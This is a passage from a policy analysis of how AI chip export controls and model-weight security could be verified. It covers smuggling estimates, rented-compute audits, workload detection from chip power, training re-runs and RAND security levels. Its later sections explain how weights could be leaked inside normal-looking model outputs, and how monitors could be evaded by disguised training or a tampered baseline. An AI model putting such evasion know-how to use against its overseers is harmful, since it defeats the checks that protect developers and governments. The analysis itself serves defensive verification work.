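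The newest estimate is the hardest to interpret because SemiAnalysis, the research firm that made it, did not disclose the number or types of chip. In November 2026, the firm said that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. If SemiAnalysis counted the power of complete data centres, at 1.5 kW a chip, the total is about a million H100s, which is within Epoch AI's range. If it counted only the chips' rated power, the total could be 1.5 million B200s, equivalent to about 3.4 million H100s measured by TPP.

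The larger reading is hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimated in April 2026 that China had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents from all sources, including chips made in China and chips rented abroad. But ChinaTalk was confident in this figure only to within a factor of ten.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore company under criminal investigation, began as part of a Chinese gaming business and became one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI quotes Bloomberg's reporting that the company imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips, from 2023 to November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips.

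The difference of 50,000 chips is the main public reason to suspect large-scale diversion, but it does not show where the chips went. Some could have been in storage, on their way to a site or in a building that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

A second suspicion concerns Megaspeed's customers. It rented much of its equipment to the Chinese firm Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Such rentals were generally legal before the November 2026 rule. A third suspicion concerns Megaspeed's ownership, because C4ADS found a network of owners who may have ties to China. US officials also suspect a former executive, Alice Huang, of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls the spying claim groundless, and no court has ruled on it. Megaspeed says Huang left in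 August 2025.

The official record on Megaspeed contains less than the press reports. Investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, along with six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that BIS cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. BIS can meet that standard without proving that any chips were diverted.

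Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is also on the list. Alibaba called that listing "erroneous" and said the unit had never diverted restricted chips.

The delay is hard to defend if officials had enough evidence to find a risk in 2025. Democratic lawmakers are examining whether Nvidia influenced the investigation, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Governments also cooperated poorly, so each could see only part of the route. Singapore said it had received "limited information or assistance" from the United States in its own 2025 inquiry, and Malaysia said neither country had made a formal request, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

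### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required a permit to re-export American ones. On 12 November 2026, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced plans for a law that would make data centres report their operators, their locations, how many chips they import and how much electricity they use. He said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*.

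Comparing the number of chips with electricity use could expose a gap as large as Megaspeed's. At 1.5 kW each, 136,000 working chips would draw about 204 MW, while 86,000 would draw 129 MW. An official who saw the lower figure would have good reason to ask what had happened to the other 50,000 chips. They might only be idle, so the official would still need to send someone to check.

Smaller losses would be hard to detect because power use gives only a rough estimate of the number of chips. A data centre that draws 30 MW could hold between 20,000 and 25,000 H100s if each chip uses 1.2 to 1.5 kW, including its share of the power for other equipment. The difference of 5,000 chips is more than six times the US remote-access limit. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* makes the same general objection and notes that Johari did not say whether operators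 would have to give serial numbers or admit inspectors. An operator could also run cheap older machines to keep the electricity bill high.

Operators would have to pay for power they reserve but do not use, which would make it more expensive to keep an empty data centre as cover. The government expects to put a data centre bill before parliament in 2027. The ministry currently has no details of the operators' Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. Johari said operators would have to declare only chips under US export controls.

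### Chips made in China

That exemption makes sense for a country trying to help enforce American law, but it leaves out Chinese-made chips such as Huawei's Ascend series. Most of the checks on declared chips leave them out too. BIS has no export filings for an Ascend chip made and used in China, Nvidia has no record of selling it, and it contains no Nvidia key for answering a landmark server. Even if Congress required location checks on every American chip, they would not cover Chinese-made ones.

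Estimates of China's AI chip output vary widely. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a forecast that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, or about 1 to 2 per cent of American output. SemiAnalysis thought Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if they made nothing else, although a shortage of fast memory could prevent many of those from being finished. Even 62,000 B300-equivalents would have a combined TPP of about 3.3 billion, enough for some 280 clusters at the US remote-access limit.

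China breaks no American rule by using chips it has made itself, but those chips make smuggled ones harder to find. A satellite image of a new 50 MW data centre in China does not show whether it contains Huawei chips, H200s bought under licence or smuggled B200s. An analyst could try to subtract the Huawei and licensed chips from China's total computing power and treat the remainder as smuggled, but if her estimate of Huawei's output were off by a few hundred thousand chips, the remainder would be off by the computing power of those chips. To do better, she would need production records from Chinese factories or someone inside the data centre.

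## Checking who uses rented computing power, and for what

A barred customer can use a chip over the network while it stays in the building named on its licence. The chip will pass an inspection, a recall and a timed location check because it hasn't moved. Such renting grew in the early 2020s, as BIS tightened its controls on chip sales to China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, and companies built data centres in the region to supply computing power to China.

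To find out who is using the chips, someone has to look into the customer and the provider's accounts. Avellar and Grunewald describe four checks and rate none of them "high" for effectiveness:

| Check | What the checker does | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer screening | Traces the customer's owners and looks for them on government blacklists | Medium | Not invasive |
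| Screening audit | Confirms that the seller screened the customers it should have | Medium | Not invasive |
| Line-of-business check | Compares the declared use with the customer's actual business | Low | Not invasive |
| Capacity audit | Adds up the computing power that a provider gave each customer | Medium | Relatively invasive |

"Medium" means that a check gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated evader can get around it. Avellar and Grunewald wrote before the November 2026 rule, so they presented capacity audits as something BIS might need later, but BIS needs them now.

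### Who the customer is

Sellers already collect a customer's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald would add the names of directors and large shareholders, the intended use, the addresses of the data centres, and every parent company with its percentage stake. The seller or an auditor would check the names against the Entity List, the sanctions lists and the list of military users, then sign a form saying that it had resolved any warning signs. Software can search corporate filings for most of this information, but it will miss an owner who isn't in its data.

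In a screening audit, BIS would match these forms against export licences and shipping records. This would reveal if a seller had shipped 2,000 chips to a company without filing a form for it, but not if a form listed a false owner.

Ownership is easy to misread even when the filings are accurate. Suppose a company in Shanghai owns 60 per cent of a company in the Cayman Islands, which owns 60 per cent of a cloud customer in Singapore. Multiplying the stakes gives the Shanghai company only 36 per cent of the customer, but it controls the customer because it can outvote the other owners at both levels. An auditor therefore has to check who controls each company in the chain, as well as calculate the combined stake.

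Lawyers also describe the legal test differently. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) applies it to companies that are headquartered in a listed country or have an ultimate parent company headquartered in one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also includes companies that individuals in those countries own or control. If a woman in Shanghai personally owns a company headquartered in Singapore, only the second description covers it, because the company has no parent company. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) notes that BIS expects customer checks to cover "any direct or indirect ownership or control", so the provider should find her under either description.

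A shell company with a hired local director and no public record of its real owner will get past most screening. An auditor then needs evidence that isn't in a company register, such as who pays the bills and who instructs the staff.

### Whether the stated use makes sense

In a line-of-business check, the customer declares what it does, what work it plans to run and where. An auditor who knows the country compares this with business registers and annual reports. The auditor would question why a small biology laboratory was renting an unusual amount of computing power.

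The low rating seems right, because an evader can set up or buy a company whose business would justify heavy computing. Avellar and Grunewald also point out that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need unusual amounts of computing power, so the customer's usage might look ordinary.

A business register also cannot show that a customer uses its chips only for a recommender system, as BIS's exemption requires. The exemption is unclear too. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) found that BIS exempts these systems in the regulation, but writes in the explanatory part that operators may continue serving them for 90 days and then need a licence.

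### An audit of 900 chips

Suppose a provider in Malaysia declares 600 H100s for a China-based company at one site and 300 for the same company at another. In TPP:

600 × 15,832 = 9,499,200

300 × 15,832 = 4,749,600

total = 14,248,800

Each site is below the limit of 12,000,000, but together they exceed it by about 19 per cent. The provider must either get a licence or take back 143 chips.

The auditor can add the two figures only if the sites operate as a single pool. She should ask for the network plan, the settings of the software that assigns jobs to chips, and the traffic logs between the sites. A single job that ran on chips at both sites would be strong evidence that they operate as one pool.

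She also has to know whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. If the 300 chips served a second, unrelated Chinese company, both customers would be below the limit as Katten describes it, because its description refers to "a" company. Morrison Foerster refers to "companies" and suggests that operators consider separating the capacity that serves them from everyone else's, which seems to favour counting the two customers together. BIS should settle this, because providers will otherwise pick the reading that suits them.

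In the method that Avellar and Grunewald outline, the provider would compile its allocation logs and bills for each customer, check that they add up to all the chip-hours it billed, and report twice a year. It would also calculate the total work done:

operations = peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × seconds × number of chips

Running 900 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed performs about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations. A provider that has only billing records would have to assume the percentage of peak speed, but the TPP limit doesn't depend on that percentage.

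Now suppose the provider lists the 300 chips under a reseller in Singapore, which secretly passes them on to the same Chinese company. On paper that company has 9.5 million TPP and nobody needs a licence. Several records could expose the split:

| Record | Sign that one customer is behind both accounts |
|---|---|
| Allocation logs | One job uses both groups of chips, or both groups repeatedly start and stop together |
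| Login records | The same users, access keys or internet addresses appear on both accounts |
| Network and storage logs | Training data or model weights move between the two groups |
| Payments | One bank account pays both bills, or the reseller pays just after receiving a similar sum |
| Support requests | The same engineers ask for help with both accounts |
| The reseller's contracts | The Chinese company is the reseller's customer |

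A careful reseller could separate the logins and payments. The network traffic would be much harder to hide if the Chinese company used all 900 chips to train one model, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly. If the company used the 300 chips for a separate task, that evidence would not exist, and the auditor would depend on the reseller's books. The provider may have no right to see those books unless it asked for that right in advance. Katten advises data centres to include bans on restricted resale and a right to audit in their contracts, and to track capacity by group of related customers.

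If the reseller rented the 300 chips from a different provider, neither provider would hold all the records. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a system for sharing warning signs, like the one financial institutions use against fraud. Providers would have to tell competitors something about their own customers, so they may join only if BIS insists or runs the system itself.

In November 2026 Nvidia told its data centre customers that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to one Chinese company and meet this requirement while being more than six times over the BIS limit.

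### Telling training from running a model

The TPP limit applies whatever the customer does with the chips, but the type of work matters for the recommender exemption, for conditions attached to licences, and for any future agreement that bans large training runs but lets companies keep serving their existing models.

A provider can learn something about how customers use its chips from ordinary records, such as bills and traffic totals. A large training run tends to hold a fixed block of chips for weeks, with heavy traffic among them and little to the outside. A model that serves the public receives many small requests, which rise and fall with the time of day. But a company that runs a model over a huge stored batch of documents also holds its chips for a long time and gets few requests from outside, so its records would look a lot like those of a training run.

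The chips' own sensors give better evidence. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, with up to eight chips at a time. Their program separated training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the runs that weren't training. On the hardest disguised workloads, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent.

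Even a 3 per cent false-alarm rate produces many false alarms if training is rare. Suppose 100 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are training. At the rates Rahman and Tajdari measured, the program would detect about 99 of them but also flag about 303 other jobs, so about three-quarters of its alarms would be wrong. A provider could use the program to decide which customers to question, but an alarm alone would hardly justify cutting a customer off.

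A cloud customer can't easily falsify these readings, because the provider controls the underlying machine. If the provider itself is under suspicion, the chips need tamper protection that does not yet exist, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). An inspector could instead attach her own sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp measured the power draw of a single H200 chip with an external probe. Their program distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were new to it.

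Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach, recording only permitted work and having the monitor flag anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of cheating. The monitor found all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

These are excellent results for one H200 and a very small model (168 million parameters). But the chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours, and Kimpson tested the monitor on less than half an hour of permitted activity. If each of 900 chips raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, an inspector would receive about 2,450 a day.

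The operator could also tamper with the recording of permitted work, because it controls the chip while the inspector makes the recording. Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches of permitted work that set the alarm level. The monitor then missed every stretch of one kind of disguised training and raised no extra alarms that would have revealed the problem. It still flagged more than 99 per cent of undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with an ordinary training run would have thought it was working. She would have to watch the original recording closely and test the monitor with disguised training too.

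A single meter on a building's power supply would be far easier to install than a probe on every chip. In a large training run, all the chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way over a full day. In small experiments, the disguise required roughly two to nearly four times as much computing to train the model equally well.

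However, all the power data came from a simulation, in which the main training run used 90 per cent of the AI equipment's peak power. The 900 chips in the Malaysian audit would be less than 5 per cent of those in a data centre with 20,000, so other customers' work could easily hide their power pattern. The method suits a site with one large user better than an ordinary cloud data centre.

Power is also a poor measure of the amount of hidden work, because the energy an operation uses depends on the data and the number format. From measurements on Nvidia's older A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, a power meter alone could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster format than the declared work.) The limit fell to 5.9 per cent, or about 53 chips' worth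 of work for 900 chips, under the tightest restrictions, which included letting the inspector repeat the declared work and measure its power.

### Re-running part of a training run

If a developer declares a training run, a verifier can repeat parts of it. Much of the work on this goes back to a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* A check of this kind has three steps:

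1. The developer records the code, data, settings and random choices, and saves the weights at regular intervals. It gives the verifier a digital fingerprint of each saved copy, so it can't change them later.
2. After the training, the verifier picks some intervals at random.
3. On a computer that both sides trust, the verifier loads the weights from the start of each interval, repeats the training and compares the result with the weights saved at the end.

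The verifier has to start from the saved weights. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest runs with different random starting points end with different but valid weights, so repeating the whole run from a new start would prove nothing.

As with missing chips, if 5 per cent of the intervals are false, 59 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. With 1,000 intervals, the verifier would have to repeat about 6 per cent of the training. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, that would take 900 H100s more than six months at 40 per cent of peak speed, so the verifier would need a large data centre too.

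Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so even an honest re-run rarely gives an identical result. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *OVIG* by measuring how much honest runs differed across ten graphics processors and rejecting any result outside that range. In tests on language and image models, the system wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of honest results under fixed settings, and up to 1.1 per cent when the settings changed. None of the attacks they tried succeeded, including one designed to stay within the permitted range. The checks added 14.3 per cent to the computing required.

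If each of 59 intervals had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of a wrong rejection, an honest developer would fail at least one of them about a quarter of the time. A verifier should therefore repeat a failed interval before accusing anyone.

A bigger obstacle to using *OVIG* for export controls is that it assumes the customer is honest, when the customer may be the one hiding something. Su and colleagues designed it for a customer who pays a cloud company to adapt an existing model and worries that the company will cut corners. It relies on the customer to publish an honest description of the job and on honest people to set the permitted range. Su and colleagues also did not test it on the initial training of a leading model, which is a much larger job.

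A successful re-run also does not show what else the chips did. Baker and colleagues require the verifier to show that the declared work produces the claimed result, and that the developer could not in practice have produced the declaration without doing that work. To rule out a second, secret run, the verifier must also account for the remaining chip time. Over 90 days, 900 chips provide 1,944,000 chip-hours. If the declared run used 1.5 million of them, the verifier must still find out how the other 444,000 were used.

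Shavit proposed having chips occasionally save a record of the weights in their memory, to link a declared run to particular hardware. Scher and Thiergart judged that this was one to five years away. Researchers have demonstrated re-running for smaller, outsourced jobs, but the full system for leading models is still a design.

### Training a model for someone else

None of these technical checks can show who a model was trained for. Suppose a Singaporean developer with no Chinese owners rents 800 H100s, or about 12.7 million TPP, and trains a model for a company in Shanghai. The developer passes the ownership check, and even a perfect re-run of the training would confirm only what the developer trained. BIS counts this as restricted use, but the evidence is in the developer's business records. An auditor would look at who paid for the training, who supplied the data, who owns the finished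 model and where the developer sent the weights.

A provider can see some of what a customer does with rented computing power. If the customer sends a terabyte to an address in China just after training ends, the provider has good reason to ask questions, although the customer could send the file to its own office first. Katten recommends making customers state what they will use the computing power for, including any model training. A customer can lie, but the statement makes it harder to claim later that it misunderstood the rule.

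The case is harder if the developer trained the model for itself and licensed it to the Shanghai company six months later, because the provider may have had no reason to suspect anything during the rental. An investigator would need to know when the two companies first discussed the deal, and the messages that would show this are unlikely to be on the provider's servers.

### Privacy laws and the providers' objections

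Audits must also comply with the host country's laws. Privacy laws mainly protect individuals, so they seldom prevent a provider from reporting how many chips a company rents. But they can apply to the names of owners and directors, and to login records that identify employees. The European Union, for example, restricts sending personal data abroad, and a demand from an American agency doesn't by itself lift the restriction.

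This could put a provider in a difficult position, because BIS treats both inability and refusal to supply customer information as warning signs. A local auditor could examine the records inside the country and send BIS only the result, such as "no owner in a listed country" and the total TPP. BIS would have to accept a finding it could not fully check, which seems reasonable for a low-risk customer.

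Providers have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule. They can fairly object that they don't know their customers' customers and that tracing them costs money. Avellar and Grunewald would limit the more demanding checks to customers above a certain size, sparing most small users. A provider that rents hundreds of AI chips to one reseller can afford to ask who will use them.

Confidentiality is a stronger objection, since a customer may not want anyone to know how it trains its models. Rahman and Tajdari reply that their readings reveal nothing about the data, weights or training settings. That reply is weaker for faster and more sensitive instruments. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which observers worked out a model's architecture from the magnetic field around a chip. An inspector who only wants to know whether a customer is training a model should use the slowest sensor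 that can detect this, and keep the raw recordings on site.

Providers can also dispute BIS's claims about the legal status of past rentals, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable". An auditor should be slow to treat missing allocation logs from before the new rule took effect as a sign of guilt, but providers have a much weaker excuse for missing logs of later rentals.

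## Checking that weights are protected where they are held

An auditor cannot count the copies of a weight file, so she can only judge how hard the file is to copy, which depends on who is trying. A developer that can keep out a criminal gang may have little chance of keeping out an intelligence agency that targets it.

The usual scale for rating how well weights are protected comes from RAND's 2024 report on model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 methods that attackers could use to help steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. It defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker each should usually stop.

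| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A second proof of identity at login, and a log of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them, approval by more than one person |
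| SL4 | Leading cyber powers in their standard operations | Encryption while the model runs, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network |

At SL5, the developer keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. Nobody works near the weights unsupervised, and strict transfer rules stop even authorised staff from taking out large amounts of data. Software and hardware come only from the developer or from extremely reliable suppliers. In 2024, RAND considered this level not yet achievable and thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

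RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 9 per cent with two layers, 0.8 per cent with four and less than 0.01 per cent with eight. But if one administrator's account can switch off all eight, the developer in effect has only one layer, so an auditor should look for such accounts early.

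A state that keeps trying can become likely to succeed even if each attempt has only a small chance. An attack with a 5 per cent chance of working is more likely than not to succeed at least once in 14 independent attempts. RAND thinks that some states can run SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, though not all against the same target.

The experts agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top intelligence agency. RAND says the levels are guidance and not a complete standard. Even if an auditor finds every SL4 measure in place, whether those measures would stop a particular agency is therefore still a matter of opinion.

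### What developers and governments have adopted

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, recommends a RAND level for each dangerous capability a model might reach. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, uses its own levels. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under one of these, ASL-3, with more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state.

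In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that ASL-3 does not cover states that target the company specifically. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. This is a large exclusion, because these insiders are best placed to copy the weights. Anthropic says that stopping such attackers would take more investment in security than it has achieved, so as of February it did not claim it could keep its weights from a determined state.

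Anthropic recommends more than this for the industry. Its 2026 policy names SL4 and calls for protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But Anthropic writes in the policy that it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. In *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the newsletter attacksurfaceai puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. That opinion may overrate Anthropic, since RAND's SL3 covers insiders.

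Governments have mostly asked developers to describe their security. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to say which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Neither requires a specific level of protection against foreign intelligence services.

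California's law also counts a theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. A June policy proposal from Anthropic (2026) would count any unauthorised exfiltration. That definition is much more useful for verification, because the harm from a theft may come years later and may be impossible to trace back to it.

Established security standards help a little. Anthropic says it has tried to align its programme broadly with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, which all have professional auditors. Those auditors check that a company has sensible controls and follows them, but they do not simulate attacks by a foreign intelligence service.

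Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's security still comes from Anthropic. According to the company's policy page, a trust that helps govern it has been able since April 2026 to request an outside review of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report. Anthropic has also promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and it plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support them.

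### The evidence to ask for

A written policy shows what a developer intends, but an auditor also needs records of what happened. She can check most safeguards with a simple test.

| Safeguard | Records to ask for | A test she can run |
|---|---|---|
| Few people and few copies | Every account that can reach the weights, and every place that stores them, including backups | Search the company's storage for other files of the right size |
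| Encryption in use | Signed attestations from the chips, and a list of who controls the keys | Request the key from a machine with unapproved software |
| Limits on outgoing data | The settings at every exit, and daily traffic totals | Try to send out a dummy file as large as the weights |
| Two-person approval | Requests, approvals and refusals, with times | Ask one administrator to open the weights alone |
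| Access logs | Logs kept where administrators cannot alter them | Make 20 agreed accesses and see whether all 20 appear |
| Staff vetting | The date and type of check for each person with access | Compare a random sample of access accounts with the vetting files |

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted on the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A simple calculation supports the first group. Suppose each person with access has a 1 per cent chance of working for a foreign state:

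| People with access | Chance of at least one spy | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 87% | 60% |

Two-person approval stops a lone spy but not two who approve each other's requests. It therefore works far better in a small group, which is less likely to include two spies. It also fails if the second person approves everything out of habit, so the auditor should check how often requests are refused. If the records show 1,000 approvals, most of them within seconds, and no refusals, the second person is adding very little protection.

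Copies of a model's weights are harder to keep track of than the people with access to them, and a competent spy will target the site with the weakest protection. Anthropic sells Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so an audit of only Anthropic's own systems would miss much of the equipment that runs the model. Anthropic also supplies versions of Claude for US government work on Amazon's secret and top-secret networks, which an auditor would need a security clearance to examine.

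Several of Anthropic's published controls are meant to make a stolen password useless. Staff need a physical security key and a company-managed device to log in, privileged users have to prove their identity again every hour, and the system rejects sensitive requests from outside approved network locations. These are good measures against outsiders but do much less against an employee at his own desk. Protection against insiders has to come from vetting, two-person approval and logs.

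Logs only help if someone notices what is in them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send questions to a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, but an auditor would still want to know why Anthropic's own monitoring hadn't detected the problem first.

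A mock theft gives the most direct evidence of how well weights are protected. At SL4, RAND expects the developer to keep trying to steal its own weights, by hand and with automated tools. Even if the defences stop all 30 of an auditor's attempts, the true failure rate could be nearly 10 per cent, because a system that fails one time in ten would pass 30 random tests about 4 per cent of the time. A state may also have methods the auditor has never seen.

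Staff vetting is probably the hardest item for an outside party to check. They can confirm that a background check took place but usually can't repeat it, especially if it relied on secret government files. Securing the weight file also doesn't protect what staff know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can pass on some of a developer's methods in a brief conversation.

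### What a limit on outgoing data is worth

A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. Dividing this by the speed of the connection gives the time a thief needs to send out a one-terabyte model:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 1 TB | Most data that can leave in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 10.8 TB |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 1.08 TB |
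| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 108 GB |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 10.8 GB |

The limit gives the security team time to notice a theft and stop it. If the team needs four days, a limit of 10 Mbit/s is low enough but 100 Mbit/s is not. An auditor therefore has to ask about both the limit and the team's response time, and preferably measure the response time with a surprise drill.

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced what it called "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave its systems. It did not say what the limits were. It hopes to lower them until even a thief who had broken deep into its systems would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed. To set the limits, the company also had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which it says improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

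The limit on outgoing data has to apply to the total across all exits. A hundred servers limited to 10 Mbit/s each can together send 1 Gbit/s, which is enough to move a terabyte in 2.2 hours. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

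A developer can set the limit on outgoing data very low for weights in storage, but not for a model that serves customers, because the model's answers have to leave the building. Rinberg and colleagues say that providers often send and receive hundreds of gigabytes a day. A provider that sends out 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day needs an average of about 93 Mbit/s, so a limit of 10 Mbit/s would block almost nine-tenths of those answers. At 93 Mbit/s, a thief who could use all the outgoing capacity could copy a terabyte of weights in a day.

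This may partly explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both views are reasonable if the first group was thinking of weights in a storage vault and the second of weights running a busy public service.

### Checking that the answers came from the model

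A thief who controlled a server could hide pieces of the weights in answers that look normal. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking for this by repeating some of the server's work.

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the server then picks one using random numbers, which it generates from a starting number called a seed. Anyone with the same model, question and seed can therefore work out which token the server should have picked. A server that hides information in its answers must sometimes pick different tokens.

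In the proposed system, a gateway between the server and its customers records each question, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample and works out what each token should have been. This takes less computation than generating the answers again, because the trusted server can check all the tokens of an existing answer at once. If the differences are larger than normal, the security team investigates. The check would also reveal a server running an altered or substituted model.

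Rounding differences affect this check just as they affect re-runs of training, so even honest servers' outputs do not match perfectly. The defender has to tolerate some mismatch, and a thief can try to hide information within it. Rinberg and colleagues calculated that, for a model with 30 billion parameters, their check would limit this hidden information to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic. For the provider that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, that is less than 5 gigabytes a day, so smuggling out the terabyte would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

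The rate of false alarms is less clear. The paper's abstract gives it as under 10⁻², or 1 per cent, but the list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent. Over a million honest tokens, the first rate would allow up to 10,000 false alarms and the second 100. Anyone who wanted to use the method would have to measure the rate on their own equipment.

The check also works only if the logs and the trusted server have not been tampered with, the thief cannot predict which answers the defender will sample, and the thief has no other way to get the weights out, such as a developer's laptop or a signal in the timing of the answers. An auditor would have to verify each of these conditions separately.

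A later paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), tested how well such a check works over many answers. When honest answers from four models were replayed, only 0.4 to 1.75 per cent of the tokens differed, but 41 to 87 per cent of the answers contained at least one difference. An alarm that sounded at the first difference would therefore raise too many false alarms to be useful.

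Their method keeps a running score instead. The score starts at 1, rises after a suspicious answer and falls after a normal one, and the alarm sounds if it reaches 200. A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose 10 per cent of honest answers look suspicious, and the score is multiplied by 2.8 after a suspicious answer and by 0.8 after a normal one. For an honest server, the average multiplier is:

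0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

An honest server's score therefore doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 200, however long the monitoring lasts. If half of a dishonest server's answers look suspicious, its score typically reaches 200 after about 13 answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 1 in 200 for errors in measuring the honest rate, which brings the total risk of a false alarm to 1 per cent.

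The two tests of the method used sequences of 250 answers. The attacker knew the seeds only in the harder test, which used three different leak rates, so the last column shows a range.

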